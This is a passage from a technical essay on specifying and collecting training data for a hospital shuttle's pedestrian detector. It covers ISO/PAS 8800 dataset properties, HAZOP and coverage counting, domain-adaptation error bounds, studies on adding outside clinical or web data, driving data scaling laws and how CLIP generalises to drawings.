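This was a compact detector from 2020. A newer one would probably miss fewer people, but the data would still have the same gaps. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that public datasets like JAAD are useful for exploring a problem and refining the requirements, but not sufficient for the safety case.

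### How much is enough?

Their own requirements call for a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians, distances and occlusion without defining what is sufficient. This seems to be a common difficulty. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, eight at five companies and two at universities. Six said they lacked requirements for the data's variety or criteria for its completeness. "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" asked a developer of automated driving functions. Another recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and wondered what that meant.

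Four interviewees said they had no guidelines for selecting data, and some teams followed undocumented habits that had developed over time. Three blamed an unclear ODD. Five found no suitable help in the safety standards their companies used. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a process for software.

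Ten interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. The companies' own contacts suggested whom to interview. The interviews also predate ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that directly covers datasets.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains how the specification applies the traditional stages of safety engineering to data. The team writes the dataset's requirements, designs the dataset (sources, sensors, metadata, division into training and test sets), and implements it by recording and labelling data. The team then verifies that the dataset meets the requirements, validates that it is fit for its intended use, and maintains it for as long as the system is in service.

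A dataset can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the shuttle's dataset contains the 500 night-time encounters that its requirements call for, but the hospital has since replaced the lamps along the path. The dataset passes verification, but it should fail validation because its night-time recordings show the old lighting. Datasets need maintenance because sites change after recording ends.

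ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine dataset properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several overlap with the AMLAS headings. The additions include independence, which means that no information leaks between training and test data; integrity, which means that nothing has corrupted the files; and temporality, which means that someone has considered how the data age. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for published evidence of all nine properties in the well-known driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They found only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the datasets' makers describe their data as diverse or high-quality without reporting measured label errors or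 coverage targets.

A dataset requirement can be easy to verify but do little for safety. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. This is a useful check on the labelling process, since a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail, but 10,000 images of one street on one sunny afternoon would pass. Another example limits the occlusion of pedestrians in the dataset to 70 percent. A dataset would fail if it included someone 80 percent hidden behind a parked van, but pass if every pedestrian were fully visible.

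### Working through a guideword

The team runs a safety analysis on the dataset itself to find missing requirements. One method Abbaspour and colleagues recommend is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each element of the dataset to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

For the shuttle, one element is "pedestrians on the car park path at night", and the guideword "no" gives the deviation that these pedestrians are missing from the data. The team can think of at least four causes:

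1. The recording crew goes home at six, so in summer it never records in the dark.
2. The crew records at night, but nobody happens to walk past.
3. A cleaning script deletes dark frames as faulty, as could have happened with the YouTube driving videos.
4. The frames are in the dataset, but the annotators could not see the people in them and drew no boxes.

The first three leave the detector without training on people in the dark. The fourth is worse, because training then rewards the detector for missing them. In all four cases, a test set taken from the same recordings has the same gap, so the reported miss rate stays low and the problem may go unnoticed until there is a collision.

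Each cause needs its own remedy. More evening shifts address the first, and volunteers who walk the path address the second. The engineers address the third by counting night-time pedestrians before and after every processing step. The annotators address the fourth by working on brightened copies of the images or checking neighbouring frames, in which the same person may have passed under a lamp. A requirement to "include night scenes" would have addressed only the first cause.

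Fault tree analysis instead starts with the collision and works back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each step of recording and labelling could fail. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe actions, such as the shuttle failing to brake, that arise from interactions between parts. All of these methods take a lot of expert time, and a HAZOP can examine only the elements someone has listed.

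### Counting coverage

A coverage count gives numbers to words like "sufficient range". The engineers pick the factors that they expect to affect detection and divide each into a few values:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk or dawn, lamplight, unlit night | 5 |
| Weather | dry, wet ground, light rain, heavy rain | 4 |
| Posture or mobility aid | walking, walking frame, wheelchair, drip stand, pushing a bed, crouching or fallen | 6 |
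| Distance | five bands up to 25 metres | 5 |
| Occlusion | none, under a quarter, a quarter to three-quarters, more | 4 |

There are 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 combinations, or cells. If the engineers want 20 separate encounters in each cell and can stage one every three minutes, they would need 2,400 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work for the crew, and much of it would have to be done in the rain.

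Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, takes far less time than staging every combination. The engineers choose combinations so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Six postures and five light levels make 30 pairs, so the engineers need at least 30 combinations. Thirty are enough, because they can choose the weather, distance and occlusion in each one to cover all the remaining pairs. At 20 encounters per combination, staging takes 30 hours.

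Covering every pair of values with so few combinations leaves out most sets of three. The five factors give 1,086 such triples. Each combination contains ten, so 30 combinations cover at most 300 and miss at least 72 percent. The dataset may contain wheelchair users in the dark, wheelchair users who are mostly hidden, and mostly hidden people in the dark, but no wheelchair user mostly hidden by parked cars on the unlit path. A detector that works under any two of these conditions may fail when all three occur together.

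Covering every triple of values takes at least 150 combinations. As a smaller compromise, the crew can cover all 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations of posture, light and occlusion, three factors that are dangerous together, and vary weather and distance across them.

One example of a combination is also weaker evidence here than in ordinary software testing, where a given input usually triggers a fault every time or never. A detector may find one wheelchair user at dusk and miss the next, so both training and testing need many different examples of each combination.

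### Where carefully built datasets go wrong

The table of factors has no row for clothing, so none of the 2,400 cells specifies an ambulance crew in reflective strips like those in the IIHS tests. Adding a row with four kinds of clothing raises the number of cells to 9,600. Designers leave out what they did not imagine, and the count can still show full coverage because it includes only what is in the table. The best remedy is probably to ask people who know the site, such as porters, night security staff and ambulance crews. Watching ordinary footage and noting anyone the table doesn't cover also helps.

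Ordinary recording drives have a different bias, because they mostly capture people who are out in the weather crews like to drive in. Able-bodied adults in fair weather therefore tend to dominate, and JAAD's missing groups fit this pattern. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 at the hospital uses a wheelchair and one encounter in 20 takes place on the unlit path at night. If the two are independent, the crew has to record about 4,000 encounters to get one wheelchair user in the dark, and 80,000 to get 20. Staging is the only practical way to fill such a cell. But a healthy volunteer who borrows a wheelchair and knows the shuttle is coming may not move like a patient. The engineers should mark staged recordings as such and check the detector separately on whatever unstaged recordings they have.

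Frames from one drive are near-duplicates. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian in view for six seconds produces 180 images, so a dataset of 10,000 images might contain only 56 encounters. The engineers should measure the dataset by the number of encounters, evenings and individual people, and use the number of images only to estimate storage.

The same repetition spoils a test set. If the engineers split the frames at random, pictures of the same person taken a fraction of a second apart end up in both the training and the test data, and the detector can score well by memorizing them. Abbaspour and colleagues list this as a common violation of independence, along with recording both sets on the same streets in the same weather. They cite Lilja and colleagues, who found that the measured performance of systems that draw road maps from sensor data dropped significantly once the training and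 test sets no longer shared locations.

The shuttle is a special case because it will always drive the same route. Its test images should show that route, but they should come from different days than the training images and, as far as possible, show different people.

Finally, annotators miss things, and a context-specific dataset is as prone to these errors as any other unless someone checks it. In 2020 the computer vision company Roboflow checked a driving dataset published by Udacity, an online education company, and found faults such as missing labels in about a third of its 15,000 images.

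Drawing accurate boxes is hard even for annotators who find every pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues require each box to contain the whole pedestrian, because a box that cuts off an arm could make a position error of more than 50 centimetres look acceptable. The box may also be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in either dimension. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone half a metre wide is 10 pixels wide at 50 metres, so the tolerance is one pixel. At the shuttle's 15 metres, the same person is 33 pixels wide and the tolerance is about three pixels, which is demanding but more realistic.

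The rules must also define what counts as a pedestrian. A porter pushing a patient in a bed could be labelled with one box, two or three. If annotators decide this case by case, the detector learns from contradictory examples. Paterson and colleagues suggest training the annotators beforehand and checking a random sample of their boxes afterwards. The shuttle's engineers should draw extra samples from the dark and heavily occluded images, where errors are more likely and more dangerous.

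### Starting from recorded data or a map

All these steps assume that the engineers can write down the ODD first. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recordings when expert knowledge is incomplete. Each recorded situation becomes a point x in a space whose dimensions are operating parameters such as speed and altitude. Around each point xᵢ their method places a smooth bump αᵢ, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines the bumps into a single score,

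α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)),

and a new situation is inside the ODD if its score exceeds a threshold. Two recorded situations that each contribute 0.5, for example, give a score of 0.75. If the engineers know of situations that must stay outside, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the scores there are low enough.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on an aircraft collision avoidance system whose operational design domain (ODD) was already known. More than 99 percent of the test situations that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But for the vertical part of the system, it identified only 59 to 63 percent of the situations that belonged, depending on the threshold, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

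This caution is useful, but the method derives the ODD from where the system has been, which can differ from where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay in the derived ODD if they are in the recordings, and that valid conditions drop out if nobody recorded them. A hospital that had recorded only on dry days would get an ODD without rain. Somebody also has to choose the parameters, so the method would not add reflective clothing by itself. For the shuttle, it would work best as a cross-check on the written ODD, since any region in the written ODD but missing from the derived one is a region to record next.

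Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, describe a design process for datasets recorded from lorries and trams. They list the scenarios that matter for these vehicles, check which ones existing datasets already contain, and use OpenStreetMap, a public map, to find places to record the rest. Roundabouts matter, for example, because long vehicles have little room in them. They traced the routes recorded in existing datasets on the map and found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a lorry. Within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, they found 33 roundabouts that lorries may use and 49 tram crossings.

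The 33 roundabouts are places to record, and a crew still has to drive to them. Kroth and colleagues also don't test whether a detector trained on the resulting data performs better. They say that road layout, roadside structures and the vehicle are easy to specify in advance, weather can be only partly planned for, and roadworks and the behaviour of other road users are mostly a matter of luck. Similarly, a site plan of the hospital would lead the crew to every ramp and blind corner, but it would not ensure that they encounter a patient with a drip stand.

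The National Academies committee recommends that engineers analyse the operating domain for possible sources of variation, collect a first batch of data, study how it actually varies, and revise the requirements before collecting more. The first gap the committee lists in its research agenda is the need for better tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data to meet them. Much of this work therefore still depends on the skill of individual teams.

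It also proposes a new kind of public benchmark for safety-critical tasks. Each dataset would divide its task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would have to keep the risk below a limit across a range of possible scenario frequencies, not just for one fixed mix. If a detector misses far more pedestrians at night than by day, they would have to design for the highest plausible proportion of night-time scenarios, and give night-time misses extra weight if collisions at night are also more severe. They would need enough data to measure the miss rate in each scenario separately, including scenarios that are rare at the site.

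## When adding data from outside the operating context helps and when it hurts

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have recorded and labelled 1,000 pedestrians at the hospital and could add 9,000 labelled images from the web. The extra images would reduce random error, which comes from the accidents of a small sample, such as one volunteer's unusual coat. But they would also add systematic error, because they differ from the hospital's images in consistent ways, such as how large people appear. Collecting even more web images would not remove this systematic error, because they would differ in much the same way. Adding web images helps if it reduces random error by more than it increases systematic error.

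### A toy case with one number

A detector has millions of parameters, but a toy case with a single number is enough to show the trade-off. The engineers want to estimate the average of some measurement at the hospital, and individual measurements scatter around that average with a variance of 1. Web measurements scatter just as much, but their average is 0.05 too high. This difference is the bias, b. If the engineers give the average of m web samples a weight of w, and the average of n hospital samples the remaining weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error of their estimate is

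w² × b² + w²/m + (1 − w)²/n.

The first term is the systematic error and the other two are the random error.

With 1,000 hospital samples and no web samples, the error is 1/1,000 = 0.0010. If the engineers add 9,000 web samples and treat all 10,000 alike, the web samples have a weight of 0.9. The random error falls to 0.0001, but the systematic error is (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.0020. The total error therefore roughly doubles, to 0.0021. With only 100 hospital samples, adding the same 9,000 web samples reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.0026.

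| Hospital samples | Hospital data alone | Equal pooling with 9,000 web samples | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

Equal pooling stops helping at about 420 hospital samples. The best weighting always helps at least a little, because it gives the web average less weight when the hospital average is already good. With 1,000 hospital samples, the best weight for the web average is 0.28, compared with 0.9 under equal pooling, and the error falls to 0.0007. The 9,000 web samples then reduce the error as much as 383 extra hospital samples would. An unlimited number of web samples would only match 1/b² = 400 extra hospital samples, so collecting more than the first few thousand gains almost nothing.

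However, the engineers need to know the size of the bias to find the best weighting. If they also knew its direction, they could subtract it. They can estimate the bias by comparing the two averages, but with 1,000 hospital samples the estimate has a standard error of 0.033, so a true bias of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 hospital samples, the standard error is 0.10 and the comparison is almost useless. They would need about 1,950 hospital samples for a bias of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. They therefore need hospital data even to use the web data well.

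A real detector's bias varies with the object and the conditions. Web images may be nearly ideal for learning to recognise adults walking in daylight but badly misleading about beds on an unlit path. A mixture that lowers the average miss rate can therefore raise the miss rate in the condition the engineers worry about most.

### A bound on the error in the operating context

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers that answer yes or no. For the shuttle, the question could be whether a small piece cut from an image contains a pedestrian. They call the distribution that supplies the plentiful training data the source, S, and the one in which the classifier has to work the target, T. Here the source is the web and the target is the hospital. For every classifier h in a chosen family, the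 error rates ε satisfy

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error ε_S(h) is the share of web images that the classifier gets wrong, which engineers can measure with a labelled test set from the web.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently classifiers from the family can behave on the two distributions. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of web images and some fraction of hospital images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 1 percent of web images and 21 percent of hospital images, half the divergence is at least 0.20. The two classifiers could be equally accurate on web images, in which case the engineers could not tell from web data which one to use at the hospital. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabeled images from both places.

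The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve. It is large when the labels in the two datasets contradict each other. Suppose the web and hospital datasets contain identical images, 5 percent of which show people in wheelchairs, but the web labels treat these people as background and the hospital's labels treat them as pedestrians. Every classifier then gets each of these images wrong in one dataset or the other, so λ is at least 0.05.

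The proof is short. Let h* be the best joint classifier.

1. At the hospital, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the web plus ½ d(S, T).
3. On the web, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two web errors added together.

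Adding these up gives the web error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, whose sum is λ.

If the web error is 2 percent and the other two terms have the example values above, the detector's error at the hospital is at most 27 percent, but it could be much lower, such as 3 percent.

Some teams process web images to look more like those from their own camera. This can lower the divergence, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states more generally that no amount of matching the inputs helps if the best shared classifier is bad. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that lowering the divergence may not be enough when no classifier does well on both distributions.

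### Why the bound cannot certify a detector

A safety case would need a number from this formula, but a useful one is hard to get. The divergence is the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, including pairs that nobody would train. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason such bounds are loose. For a neural network, nobody can search all the pairs, and an approximate search underestimates the divergence, which could make the system look safer than it is.

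Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds a correction, which Ben-David and colleagues give as

4 × √[(2D × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. Their own experiments used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled examples per domain. With these values and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.7, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples from each distribution, and a neural network is far more flexible than a linear classifier.

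The joint error λ is also a problem because estimating it requires labelled examples from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of these examples to estimate λ accurately would not need the source data. The engineers in the toy case had the same difficulty estimating the bias.

Later bounds have not solved this. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound on data. They then computed four themselves, for classifying handwritten digits and X-rays. All four came out above 1, which guarantees nothing. They made some of the bounds tight by using part of the training data to choose the reference point from which the bound measures the trained network.

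But even these tighter bounds require strong assumptions. An image must have the same label in the source and the target, and every image that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that no statistical test can verify the first assumption when the target data has no labels. For the shuttle, the second assumption means that the web collection could contain any scene that can occur in the hospital, which the engineers have good reason to doubt.

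The bound is more useful for comparing sources. Ben-David and colleagues tested it with a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods into positive and negative. They approximated the divergence between two product types by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart. The more easily it could do this, the more accuracy the first classifier lost when trained on one type and tested on the other.

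The shuttle's engineers could rank outside datasets in the same way, but the second classifier could probably separate the shuttle's frames from any web photograph by the lens and camera height alone, which would make every web source look equally distant. Comparing only cut-out pedestrians, scaled to the same size, might be more informative.

### How much weight to give each dataset

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on both datasets at once. The learner minimises

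α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples),

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 ignores the source, and setting it to the target's share of the examples gives equal pooling. Pretraining on web images and then fine-tuning on the hospital's images is a less explicit way of giving the hospital's images more weight.

According to the bound, the best α depends on how much source and target data there is and on how far apart the two domains are. A is the total penalty for the difference between the domains (half the divergence, its correction and λ). Once there are D/A² target examples, the bound is lowest when the source data is ignored, however much of it there is. In the paper's illustration, D = 1,601 and A = 0.715, so this happens at about 3,130 target examples. In the experiments on reviews, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave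 low test error.

The advice to drop the source completely comes partly from the bound's bias penalty, which is proportional to the source's weight, so even a small weight adds a noticeable penalty. In the toy case, the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so a small enough weight always helps. The threshold of 3,130 target examples doesn't apply to a neural network. With a VC dimension of 10 million and the same penalty, the formula gives a threshold of about 20 million, but neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest. The engineers should still give outside data less weight as the hospital's own dataset grows.

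### Records from other hospitals

The clearest experiments on adding outside data use clinical records, which are tables of measurements rather than images. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used data from 12 American hospitals in a public database of intensive-care stays. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,500 patients to predict which would die, and tested them on 400 others. They then added a second hospital's 1,500 training patients and tested again at the first hospital.

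The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With the simplest model, a logistic regression, adding hospital 443's data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues looked for a way to predict this before training. Differences in the hospitals' age, race, sex and mortality statistics did not correlate significantly with the loss of accuracy when a model moved between hospitals. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart predicted the loss better, much as in the experiments on reviews. The more easily it separated the records, the worse a model from one hospital tended to do at the other, but the correlation was weak, at −0.30, and accounted for about 9 percent of the variation.

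Similarity was still a good enough guide for choosing between groups of hospitals. At hospital 199, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local data alone. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, although both additions quadrupled the amount of data. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842. The effect of adding data also depended on the type of model. For a small neural network at hospital 443, even data from the three least similar hospitals improved the result slightly.

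Most of the hospitals had mortality between 5 and 10 percent, so a test set of 400 patients contains only 20 to 40 deaths. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 at a single hospital are therefore weak evidence. Shen and colleagues repeated each experiment 25 times with different models and data splits, which makes the overall pattern more credible than any one figure.

A better average also doesn't mean that every group of patients benefits. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals reduced accuracy for the worst-served group from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199, but raised it from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443. Shen and colleagues suspect that small groups explain the drop at hospital 199.

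In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used the same 12 hospitals, trained models on 1,000 local patients plus 1,000 from another hospital, and measured accuracy separately for each ethnic group. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1. For White patients, the best choice raised accuracy by 2.3 points and the worst lowered it by 3.4. The median choice raised accuracy by less than one point in both groups.

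The obvious strategies for choosing which hospitals' data to add did not work. Data from hospitals with a larger share or number of patients from a group was no more likely to improve accuracy for that group. Neither was data from hospitals whose patients in the group were similar to the original hospital's, although similarity had helped somewhat with the overall score in the earlier study. Even adding more data from the same hospital sometimes lowered accuracy for a minority group.

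Tan and colleagues found that accuracy tended to improve when an added data source narrowed the gap between the share of patients in a group who the model predicted would die and the share who did. Part of this relationship is built in, because the gap can never be larger than the model's error rate. Calculating the gap also requires known outcomes for patients from that group at the target hospital.

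Some of the unpredictability is probably noise, because many of the groups were tiny. At hospital 458, nearly every addition of data improved overall accuracy but reduced accuracy for patients recorded as "Other". Only 132 of that hospital's 2,456 patients are in this group, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and a change in the result for one patient would shift the group's accuracy by almost five points.

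The hospital's shuttle team cannot apply any of these numbers to pedestrian detection. Shuttle footage from a neighbouring hospital would be the closest equivalent, and would probably resemble the team's own recordings more than web images do. The team should still add it on a trial basis and compare miss rates with and without it, both overall and separately for wheelchair users and night scenes. If the test set includes only 20 wheelchair users, though, the team will be able to detect only a very large effect for that group.

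### Mixing web sources

For images, researchers have mostly studied which web sources to combine. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on captioned images from six sources, with 5 to 15 million images each: Flickr (the YFCC collection), LAION, Reddit, Shutterstock, Wikipedia and a broader web crawl. They then tested how well the models named objects in ImageNet photographs and in four shifted versions of that test, including sketches and photographs of objects from unusual angles or against unusual backgrounds.

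Nguyen and colleagues measured robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on a shifted test with its accuracy on ImageNet. When they plotted one against the other, models trained on the same source fell along a line, and a larger training set moved a model further along it. A source counts as more robust if its line is higher, meaning its models lose less accuracy under the shift. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images did best on unusual angles and backgrounds. Careful curation, as on Wikipedia, did not guarantee an advantage.

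Next they mixed 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION. The resulting models were more robust than those trained on the worse source alone, but less robust than those trained on the better one. Using all 15 million images from each source, which doubled the total to 30 million, left the models on almost the same line, so a lack of data does not explain the result. As the proportions of the mixture changed, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

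This matches the toy case, in which pooling a good source with a worse one gives an average of the two. The extra images may still have helped, since a model can become more accurate on both tests while staying on the same line. Web-trained models can also be much more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but adding a second web source does not reliably combine the strengths of both sources.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of a mixture without training on it. They trained one model per source and averaged the models' outputs, and the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixed data. A team that already has models from two sources could use this method to estimate how robust a model trained on the combined dataset would be.

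The experiments tested how well a fairly small network, trained on at most 30 million images, names the main object in a picture. Finding a small, half-hidden pedestrian is a different task, and nobody has shown that detectors follow the same pattern. The result is still a good reason to doubt that merging another web collection into an existing one is alone enough to make it safer for the shuttle.

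### More data from the same roads

The engineers could also record more of their own data instead of adding outside data, but this has diminishing returns too. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured these returns on NVIDIA driving data recorded in more than ten countries. They trained a network on 16 hours of driving and kept doubling the amount up to 8,192 hours, with the same mix of roads, light and weather. The network does more than perception, because it also predicts the car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. Its error is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

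The error fell roughly along the curve

error = E + B × (hours)^c,

where c is about −0.4 and E is a floor that no amount of data would remove. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6 percent. From the fitted curve, Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000. These figures are likely to be too low. When they fitted the curve to the smaller datasets only, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192.

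The last percent of improvement takes so much data because the fitted error floor is only about 7 percent below the error at 8,192 hours. But that floor depends on the network as much as on the data. A network with a larger image encoder reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so a team whose results have levelled off should try a larger model before recording more data.

Improvement also differed between manoeuvres, which the average doesn't show. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data and improved fastest, while lane changes made up 3 percent and improved more slowly. At 8,192 hours, the dataset has roughly 250 hours of lane changes. Doubling that would take another 8,192 hours of random driving, or roughly 250 hours of recording only lane changes.

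Better predictions on recorded data did not always lead to better driving. Naumann and colleagues let their networks steer a simulated car in two motorway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the road stopped increasing at about a kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. One likely cause is that the data came from competent drivers, so adding more of it would still rarely show the network the view from a car drifting out of its lane.

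*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what driving models learn as the training data grow. The models received the positions of surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so the results concern prediction and planning, not detection. A model that imitated recorded drivers improved up to about 20,000 nine-second scenes and then levelled off. Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to infer where the model expected other vehicles to go from its internal activity. With more data, the model became better at disregarding irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions it still identified the critical vehicle too late.

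Most recorded driving is uneventful, so thousands of ordinary scenes give a model many examples of distant cars it can ignore and very few of cars about to cut in. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly sampled ones.

Whether added data help also depends on what the model is trained to predict from them. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang et al., 2025) trained driving models on one public dataset, then fine-tuned them on a smaller one that looked similar but contained more difficult manoeuvres. Models trained to predict only the driver's actions often did worse with the first dataset than without it, because they had picked up its driving habits. Models that also had to predict future camera images did better with it. The outside data helped with what the two datasets had in common, which was how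 roads look rather than how cars move on them.

In a separate test on a private dataset, Li and colleagues increased the training data from 700,000 to 70 million frames. Average position error fell by 4 percent for one model that learned only actions and by 34 percent for the version that also predicted images. A second action-only model improved by 22 percent, so not every action-only model levelled off. The test set had only 100 scenarios.

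Similar reasoning supports pretraining the shuttle's detector on web images and fine-tuning it on the hospital's own recordings. It also supports spending the recording budget on staged rare encounters, because an extra month of ordinary daytime footage would mostly add examples of walking adults, whom the detector already finds.

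## Performance in conditions nobody planned for

The engineers can stage a rare encounter only if somebody has thought of it, and their table of factors, which left out clothing, probably has other gaps. A designed dataset contains what its designers foresaw, plus whatever else happened to pass the camera. The strongest argument for web data is that a broad collection may contain much of the rest because somebody photographed it. If one web image in a million shows a person riding a one-wheeled electric board, the English part of LAION-5B has about 2,300 such images, while the hospital's own dataset probably has none.

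Web data could help in two ways. The collection may include the condition the engineers did not foresee, so the network will have trained on it. Or its breadth may teach the network features general enough to work even in conditions the web doesn't contain. The second would be far more useful to the hospital, because it would not depend on what other people happened to photograph.

### Photographs, drawings and CLIP

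CLIP models are much better at naming objects in drawings than models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this was only because CLIP had seen very similar drawings during training. The researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each sketch in a standard test set, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of CLIP features.

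Removing close look-alikes of the test sketches cut 8.3 million images from the training data. A CLIP model trained on the rest named 44.8 percent of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2 percent before the deletion. Based on the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on sketches, a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would name about 14 percent of the sketches correctly. Close look-alikes therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

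However, the deletion removed individual look-alikes and left most other drawings in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4 percent of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these labels. They then selected 57 million natural images from LAION, trained a CLIP model on these alone, and compared it with models trained on the same number of images with renditions included.

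| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them and generalised about as poorly as ImageNet models do. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for it. The 17.8 percent may be slightly generous, because about 2 percent of the images the classifier accepted as natural could be errors, which would leave about a million non-natural images in the training data.

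The photographs were still useful. A model that had trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines whether a network that has seen drawings can recognize an object it has never seen drawn. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues controlled exactly which objects appeared in which style. They trained CLIP models mainly on photographs, added clip art, paintings and other styles, and tested all the models on sketches of the same objects.

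| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside that list instead | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of styles helped even when sketches were missing, but it did not replace sketches of the right objects. Including sketches of only some of the objects could be slightly worse than including none. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut, labeling every sketch as one of the objects sketched in training. Sketches of unrelated objects don't encourage this mistake in the test, and they raised accuracy well above the 30.1 percent.

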